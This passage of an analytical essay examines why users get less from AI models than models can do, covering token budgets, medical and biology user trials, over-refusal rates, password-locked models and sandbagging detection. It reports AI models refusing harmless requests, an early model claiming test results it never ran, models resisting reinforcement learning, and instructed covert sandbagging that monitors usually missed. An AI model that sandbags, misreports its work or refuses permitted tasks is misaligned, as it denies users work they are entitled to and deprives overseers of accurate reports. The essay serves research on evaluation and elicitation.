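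Feedback probably explains some of the rest. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text that proves it broke in. It learns whether it has succeeded, so it can keep trying until it does. An agent that writes software may stop because it wrongly believes it has finished, and more tokens won't help then. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Spending more improved results on Cybench, an attack test where agents could explore further and recover from errors, but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive analysis.

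The comparisons also use different baselines. METR in 2024 and Davidson and colleagues measured improvements over raw or lightly trained models, while Liu and Han compared one competent scaffold with another. A user who has been copying code in and out of a chat window could gain a lot from any decent coding agent, and then almost nothing from switching to a second one.

The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why a larger budget might raise a score. More computation may produce better work on the same task, or a long task may simply need more tokens, just as it needs more of a person's time. If an agent needs 20 million tokens to rebuild a program and a tester stops it at 5 million, the extra tokens would let it finish the task rather than draw out a hidden ability. In both cases, the low score understates what the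 model can do for someone who pays for the whole job.

### Who can afford it

An individual or a small business with one important problem can afford a run with a large token budget. In March 2026, AISI put the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10, and the maximum at under $60. Testing a model costs much more because it takes many runs. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

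The longest tasks are beyond most people's casual use. AISI mentions an agent that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would have taken an engineer weeks. At $60 per 50 million tokens, that would cost about $1,200, which is cheap for a company compared with weeks of an engineer's salary but expensive for a student. Subscribers to a chat service may not be able to buy a run this long, because the provider decides how much they can use.

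Larger budgets also bring diminishing returns. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds 4 points, the next 4 points require another 10 million tokens, and the 4 after that another 20 million. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It is high for very small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that are already hopeless.

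Past some level of spending, the user may do better to hire a person than to spend more on an agent. A METR post (2026) suggests that on most tasks today, agents' scores level off sooner than people's as spending rises. Switching to a better model may also help more than using more tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

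### Separating the causes

No study has varied the scaffold, the budget and the feedback together on current models. Researchers could do this by giving several generations of models the same few hundred tasks, both in a plain loop and in the developer's own scaffold, with budgets from 1 million to 100 million tokens. They would provide feedback in half of the runs and repeat every combination. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while 45 tasks are too few to reliably detect a difference of any size.

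Researchers should tell the agents their budgets in advance so that the agents can plan accordingly. They should score each agent's final answer and record whether it found a correct answer at any point. If extra tokens help agents find correct answers but don't improve the final answers, users need better ways to check answers more than they need larger budgets. If extra tokens improve both, and results vary no more between scaffolds than between repeated runs of the same scaffold, users should pick any competent scaffold and spend their money on longer runs.

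Such an experiment would be expensive, though shorter runs could replace some of the long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve, so researchers would still need long runs on the hardest tasks.

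## How much do ordinary users obtain?

Most people type a question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it, without building scaffolds or paying for runs of 50 million tokens. Researchers can measure what people gain this way by randomly assigning them to work with or without a model. They can also give the same task to the model alone to see how much of its skill users don't obtain.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

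Bean and colleagues made both comparisons in their study of chatbots and medical advice. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a short written scenario. Each person judged up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

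Three groups each used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each model also received the full scenarios and answered the same questions by itself.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
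| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high. If 34.5 per cent of chatbot users named one, about 48 per cent of the control group did.

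The 60-point gap between the models and their users on conditions probably overstates how much is lost when people use the models. One correct condition was enough to score, and wrong guesses were not penalised. A model asked for every relevant condition will tend to produce a long list, while people named only 1.33 on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because it has a single right answer. The models averaged 56 per cent on it and people about 43. That loss of about 13 points is still substantial, but the models weren't very good at choosing the level of care either.

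### Where the information got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they had the full scenario. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbots made their suggestions, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the users' final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to explain the first loss. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to elicit other possible causes. One user deliberately held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

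The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

The second loss occurred because people chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so people chose only slightly better than at random. Someone who copied everything the chatbot named would have scored about 69 per cent.

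Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to people's scores. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss most of the trouble real users have with it.

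The trial has limits. Its participants had only a page of text, while somebody who is really ill can check for a fever or a stiff neck when the chatbot asks. The participants were also not frightened or in pain. The models tested are now more than two years old.

Newer studies have mostly tested models without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No published trial seems to have repeated Bean and colleagues' comparison using current models and real users.

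### What beginners leave out

Early studies found that people have difficulty writing prompts. In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues gave people without AI expertise a tool for designing a chatbot and testing its prompts. The participants tried ideas as they thought of them and rarely tested a change systematically. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions, who struggled to write prompts for code and to fix the ones that failed.

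The programmers may struggle because they don't know the technical words, or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation in *Substance Beats Style* by changing the vocabulary in students' prompts. They concluded that missing information matters more than wording.

The same seems to be true in medicine. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of patients with low back pain, both models generally did better with structured clinical information than with the patient's main complaint alone. If this pattern holds, users need to know enough about the subject to tell which facts matter, and a list of clever phrases won't help them much.

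### Better models and better prompts

When a new model gives people better results, some of the improvement may come from changes in how they use it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated the effect of these changes from the effect of the model itself in an experiment with image generators. They showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible in at least ten attempts. Some people used DALL-E 2 and others used the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. A program scored how similar each image was to the target.

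People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on the similarity scale, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer. To find out how much the prompts contributed, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3:

1. The old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on the new model than on the old one. This is the gain from the model alone.
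2. The prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher on the same model. This is the gain from adapting the prompts.

The better model and users' longer prompts each account for about half of the total improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. The DALL-E 3 prompts brought no significant benefit when run on DALL-E 2, so the longer prompts helped only when the model could use the detail.

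A simple formula in the paper describes how skill and model quality might interact. Let θ be the model's ability, s the user's skill and x the effort the user puts in, with each unit of effort costing k. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx).

A user who weighs quality against effort stops at a quality of 1 − k/(θs). If k = 0.1 and the model's ability is θ = 0.5, a user with skill s = 0.5 reaches 0.6 and one with s = 1 reaches 0.8. Doubling the model's ability to 1 raises these to 0.8 and 0.9, which halves the difference between the two users.

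The experiment's results were consistent with this, since weaker participants gained more from the upgrade. The paper's claim that a better model also leads users to put in more effort is less well supported. In the formula, the optimal effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs), which rises with θ only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. In the example, the less skilled user's effort falls from about 3.7 units to 3.2 as θ rises.

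Jahani and colleagues also tested whether software could adapt prompts for users. A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt, which was the product's default. This removed 58 per cent of the gain from the better model, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning when people wanted an exact copy. Automatic rewriting meant to close the user gap can therefore widen it when the new prompt doesn't match what the user wants.

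The participants had a big advantage over most users because they could compare each result with the target and try again. A user asking about a headache can't check the diagnosis that way. People probably learn to prompt much more slowly when they can't see their mistakes.

### Novices in biology

Two studies from 2026 gave AI models to people with little experience of biology, and their results look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set 57 novices difficult questions and computer exercises, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with the models. The paper reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was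 about three and a half times as high.

Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare the two groups. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent. But on most of the tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. On one molecular biology test, the model alone scored 49.2 per cent and the novices 25.3 per cent.

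Novices working with models clearly beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8 per cent against the best model's 21.1. The paper attributes this to the back-and-forth between person and model. However, I wouldn't put much weight on this exception, because a few participants found questions from the test published in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

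Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and Bean and colleagues' participants would also have done better by copying the chatbot. But deferring more only helps when the model is more reliable than the user, which a novice has trouble judging. When Zhang and colleagues' participants with access to models said they were completely sure, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

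One weakness of the study is that it randomly assigned conditions only to the 47 participants who did the computer exercises. The other ten alternated between working with and without models on the written questions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) moved the test into a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many participants finished the three core tasks.

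Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or none. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

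Hong and colleagues found several reasons why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Of the people with models, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. People who used the models more were no more likely to grow the cells successfully, but participants chose how much to use them, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

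The two studies differ mainly in how much the person had to do. A model could write the whole answer in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in the laboratory study, a novice who received perfect instructions still had to carry them out by hand. This manual work also limits how much a chatbot can help someone, and better elicitation won't remove that limit.

### What expertise adds

People who know a subject can describe a problem well and spot a bad answer. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a language model gave the right main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of students with the model were right, and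 none of those without it were.

Medical training doesn't guarantee such a gain. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. The students may have gained more because they knew enough to use the model's suggestions but not enough to prefer their own judgment.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 for dangerous chemistry skills and reported the results in its June 2026 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It found that the model performed at a level consistent with the user's own scientific expertise. Specialists rated its help at or near specialist level. In a separate exercise, PhD chemists from outside that speciality mostly rated its help moderate. They still did significantly better than a group with only the internet, though the exercise involved just seven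 chemists with the model and three without.

In a biology exercise with a beneficial purpose, specialist knowledge seemed to matter less. Six two-person teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a PhD biologist with a language model expert. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts rated the plans from two of the three generalist teams above those from all three specialist teams, on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

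Anthropic says this suggests that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But six teams are too few to show much, since a random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so we don't know how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

The two findings can both be right, because every team in the biology exercise had someone who knew how to use the model and who might make up for a missing specialist as a chemist working alone could not. Anthropic concludes that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes substantial expertise in both the science and the models, and often several rounds of work. When users steered the model poorly, its performance fell quickly. None of these users were ordinary, so the results are better evidence of how wide the user gap can be than of where most people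 fall within it.

### Can the model ask for what is missing?

If users don't know which facts matter, perhaps the model should ask, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper calls the difference between a patient's first message and a usable description the "preformulation gap", and argues that tests should check whether models close it.

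Many tests don't let a model ask clarifying questions that a real user could answer. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the study forbade clarifying questions and required the model to pick a lettered option.

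There is some evidence that models can conduct the interview. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned people to different styles of questioning. An AI that chose its own questions was right 72 per cent of the time, and one that followed the standard questions doctors learn was right 78 per cent of the time, but the difference wasn't significant. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports that a Google system took histories from real patients before their appointments at a Boston hospital's clinic. Doctors watching for danger never had to stop a conversation. The study had no control group, so it shows that such interviews are feasible but not whether they improve care.

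A model can also answer accurately without being good at asking for missing information. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how well models sort patient-safety reports, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both judged the reports accurately, but GPT-5 almost never escalated the ambiguous ones. Some leading open models detected missing information as little as 36.5 per cent of the time.

The most impressive results come from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. It uses a test that *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes. The test turns 304 difficult published cases into step-by-step encounters. The system has to question the patient and order tests, and it gives its diagnosis once it thinks it has learned enough. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report on the study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October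 2026, gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors were generalists, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that hospitals would normally send the difficult cases to specialists. It also says that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that users will get more from AI without becoming more skilled.

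But the test excludes most of the problems that arose in Bean and colleagues' trial. The system gets its answers from a case record, not from a patient who might forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. It can order a scan, which a person at home cannot. Its diagnosis is the final answer, so no user can overlook it. The study was a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, didn't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

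Asking users good questions may not be enough. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 69 per cent of conversations, but at most 34.5 per cent of users named one, about half as many. A chatbot that asked perfect questions might mention a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. If users still took up only half of these suggestions, about 47 per cent would name one by a rough calculation, roughly the same as the control group managed without a chatbot. To do much better, the chatbot would also have to present its conclusion so that people recognise and remember it, for example by naming one most likely cause and saying plainly what to do.

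### A trial with current models

Researchers could repeat the medical trial with four groups. One would use its normal sources without AI and another would use GPT-4o, for comparison with the original trial. A third would use a current flagship model as the public gets it, and the fourth would use the same model instructed to ask questions before answering. (*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes such a prototype, which had to ask four to ten questions.) The trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 55 per cent, and about four times as many to detect a rise half as large.

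The researchers should record how much of the relevant information the user gave, whether the model reached the right conclusion and whether the user acted on it. They should also test each model alone, both with the full scenario and with only the user's first message. Half of each AI group could receive an hour of training in describing a problem and questioning an answer.

If people using the flagship model did nearly as well as the model alone, that would mean the 2024 user gap came mostly from flaws in the models that newer ones have fixed. If they did well only when the model had instructions to ask questions, providers could close much of the gap by changing a default. If the training helped as much with the new model as with GPT-4o, people would have good reason to learn the skill. If the flagship model usually reached the right conclusion but people still chose the wrong care, developers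 should spend less effort on medical knowledge and more on how their models explain their conclusions.

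## Can trained behaviour put a skill beyond the reach of prompts?

A user can describe a problem well and still get a poor result if post-training has taught the model not to attempt it. The skill may still be in the weights, but rewording the request won't help if the model responds to every version the same way. Further training might then be the only way to bring the skill out, and few users of a commercial chatbot can retrain the model.

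### Habits that hide a skill

Refusal is the most obvious of these habits. Most tests give a refusal no points, so a model that refuses more can look less able. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows for this on biology tests by counting every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, its true score is between 50 and 70. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and some of its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training rather than greater skill.

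A model may also say that it can't do something when it can. For example, an assistant trained on examples in which it had no web access might keep saying it has none after a developer connects it to a browser. Asking a model what it can do is therefore a poor test, and a model may also claim abilities it lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a coding session in which an early version of the model had no means of running code but still reported how well its new strategy had done in test runs.

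Agents sometimes stop before they have used their budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, measured the effect of stopping early on a computer security test. Whenever Mythos 5 stopped early without fully solving a task, the scaffold prompted it to continue. The average score rose from 10.44 to 10.75, or about 3 per cent, so stopping early had lowered the score only slightly on this test.

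Hedging is harder to judge because it's often the right thing to do. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right minus wrong) was about the same. Mythos 5 may have been able to correctly answer some of the questions it declined, but a user who pressed it to answer them would probably have received about as many additional wrong answers as right ones. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two models differ in other ways.

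### How often models refuse harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, Anthropic uses requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. They cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the over-refusal rate is the share that the model declines to engage with. Anthropic published these rates in September 2026, both for claude.ai, its own chat product, and for the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model:

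| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats, but the text of its system card gives no rate.

On these figures, a Fable 5.1 user on claude.ai would meet an unnecessary refusal about once in 300 sensitive but harmless requests. That is hard to reconcile with complaints like Bianco's about security work. One reason may be that Anthropic chose the requests and decided which were harmless. Another is that the rate counts only outright refusals, so it misses answers that leave out the useful part without saying so. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 without the safety classifiers used in its products,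 and a user blocked by a classifier may not know or care that the model itself would have answered.

The table also shows that refusal depends on more than training. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised over-refusal in every model without changing the weights. In Fable 5.1 it also raised the share of harmful requests handled safely, from 94.7 to 99.5 per cent. A prompt can evidently make these models more cautious. It is less clear whether ordinary rewording can make them less cautious about a harmless request, but at these rates there isn't much over-refusal left to remove.

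### Telling a habit from a missing skill

A refusal alone doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers can find out by giving the same task to a helpful-only variant, which isn't trained to refuse. The results show that a model can refuse tasks it is able to do.

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability such a campaign would need. The refusals therefore concealed little dangerous skill, though someone who saw only the refusals might have guessed otherwise.

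The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 did better on a test of this kind, scoring within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the campaign's targets are simulated. Still, a refusal from the ordinary version of either model would look much the same to a user.

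Helpful-only variants are imperfect evidence. Developers make them with further training, which could damage or improve a skill and may not completely remove the habit of refusing. They also reveal little about other habits, since a model that has learned to give short, shallow answers may go on giving them after it stops refusing.

### Locking a skill behind a password

Researchers who want to know how well elicitation works need a model with a hidden skill, and they need to know how much skill it is hiding. They know of few natural cases, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made their own. For programming, they did it roughly as follows:

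1. They took a fairly strong model with 7 billion parameters and a much weaker one with 1 billion.
2. They collected good answers to programming problems from the strong model and poor answers from the weak one.
3. They fine-tuned the strong model on both. If a problem came with the password, the model learned to give the good answer. If the password was missing, it learned to give the poor one.
4. They set the password aside and tried to restore the good answers by other means.

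The score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover, which testers of an ordinary model never know. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the skill itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

### When a few good examples are enough

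Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts that lacked the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance.

Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters conveys at most 2 bits, while a working program contains a lot of evidence about the kind of answer the trainer wants.

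The quality of the examples also mattered. Some came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. Locked models trained on these did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. Testers could have the same problem with a very capable model, because nobody may be able to write examples as good as its hidden answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills relied on examples from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions we can draw from those tests.

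When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, even training on correct reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its score with the password. The locked model probably couldn't imitate those explanations well, since examples written by the strong model did restore the skill.

Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. When the researchers locked both mathematics and programming in one model, examples of one helped to restore the other, even when each had its own password, although separate passwords also made the locks weaker. This helps testers, who may have good examples for only part of what they want to test.

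Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no examples of them. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in criticising code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model had learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the problems, so there were too few successes to reward, as in Qu's experiments.

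### Can prompts undo the lock?

All these methods change the weights, so they are of little use to someone prompting a chatbot. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, so they consider the models a poor test of prompting.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared prompts with training directly. They used two kinds of locked model from Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game*. One kind was password-locked in the usual way. The other was "circuit-broken", which means that training had disrupted the internal states behind the skill instead of teaching the model particular bad answers. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions for two versions of the Mistral model, a base version and one trained to follow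 instructions:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five solved questions | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, including five solved questions in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning and about as well as the new method. On the circuit-broken models, the same prompt left scores close to 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A different kind of prompt raised the score to 60.8 per cent on the circuit-broken base model, but only to 25.4 per cent on the instruction-trained one. So whether a prompt can recover a hidden skill depends a good deal on how the training hid it.

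The small number of training examples probably explains the poor results for fine-tuning, which seem to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues mention training with 4 and 16 examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to restore multiple-choice answers.

The new method works on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Niyigaba and colleagues first studied four models that nobody had locked. They gave each model the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded every head's output, linked the heads whose outputs varied together, and sorted the heads into groups. Heads had fewer links within their own groups under the incentive to answer wrongly, in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups.

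The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, which recovered some of the withheld answers. This recovered more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and it lowered scores by at most 1.25 points when the models had instructions to answer correctly. The version in the table goes further and adjusts the selected heads by training on a few correct answers.

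Prompts gave erratic results on these four models too. Adding five solved questions to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test from about 27 to 73 per cent, but lowered Mistral's from about 24 to 16. Adjusting the heads brought both to around 70. Only someone with the weights can do this, so it helps testers rather than users, and Niyigaba and colleagues tried it only on multiple-choice questions.

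### Do artificial locks resemble natural habits?

A fair objection to all this work is that researchers added the locks themselves through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so more of it may remove these locks unusually easily. A habit formed over months of training could be harder to remove.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models that applied sequences of simple functions to a few digits. Some models learned the skill first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent, but that number was still small. This answers part of the objection, though the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial.

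Password-locked models differ from natural ones in other ways too. A locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a natural habit might depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the strong model to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring back. The locked models imitated poor attempts at the task, some of which succeeded, so reinforcement learning had something to reward. A natural model might never make a successful attempt. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models can learn to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit a skill, although fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the skill.

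These differences suggest that natural habits could be harder to undo than artificial ones. But a natural habit may also be much weaker, because nobody designed it to hide a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models are a little like password-locked ones, except that users could avoid the problem by leaving out the introduction. None of these studies found a commercial model whose ordinary training had hidden a harmless skill from every sensible prompt, but none was designed to look for one, so this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

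### Holding back on a test

Sandbagging, or deliberately giving a wrong answer, is more worrying than an open refusal because it looks like an honest failure. Anthropic worries about it most on tests for dangerous skills, since a high score could lead the company to restrict the model.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5: 1,700 from a helpful-only version working on automated biology tests, 500 from cybersecurity tasks and 240 from tests of AI research. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging (refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort), and separately for anything strange or concerning. A researcher reviewed every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for concern.

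In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model's reasoning raised the possibility of refusing a potentially harmful task, but the model then made a proper attempt. In two, the reasoning stated an intention not to push the most harmful part of a biology task too far. In the last, the model decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its score. Anthropic had trained the helpful-only version not to hold back, so the first eight cases show that some of the habit of holding back survived that training.

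Anthropic thinks the model's doubts had little effect on the test results. They didn't lead to refusals or clearly worse work, and a wider audit found that this version often objected to misuse and then cooperated anyway. The model also tended to point out weaknesses in its own work, so Anthropic expects that expert testers would have noticed any hesitation and overcome it. Several of the tests that mattered most to Anthropic's conclusions involved harmless tasks, which gave the model no moral reason to hold back.

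These are sensible reasons, but the check could find only sandbagging that showed in the text. If a model gave a wrong answer on purpose and its reasoning showed no sign of this, the grader would probably have scored the transcript as an ordinary mistake. The grader flagged nine cases, and we don't know how many it missed. The same limitation applies to a repeat on Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic checked 800 transcripts and none scored above 1 for sandbagging.

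OpenAI has evidence that the number missed could be large. When its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and conceal it, their monitors usually failed to notice. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company probably could not catch it reliably. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and there is no sign that it sandbags unprompted.

### Finding a natural case

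Developers could look for natural cases by comparing copies of a model from different stages of its training. They would give an early copy and the finished model thousands of harmless tasks, with the best prompts they could find for each, and select the tasks where the early copy did better. They would then fine-tune the finished model on a few good examples of each task and, as a control, do the same with a model that never had the skill.

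If a handful of examples restored a skill in the finished model but not in the control, ordinary training had put that skill beyond the reach of the prompts tested. If the finished model needed as many examples as the control, later training had probably erased the skill. If the search found almost no tasks of the first kind, users could stop worrying that their chatbot has useful skills they can't reach with prompts, and pay more attention to what they ask and which tools they use.

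Anthropic could test how well its grader detects sandbagging by planting known cases among the transcripts. Researchers would tell a model to underperform on 100 tests, remove that instruction from the record and count how many cases the grader caught. Nine flagged transcripts out of 2,440 would be quite reassuring if the grader caught 90 of the planted cases, but very little evidence if it caught ten.

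## What do providers block, reroute or reserve, and should users be told?

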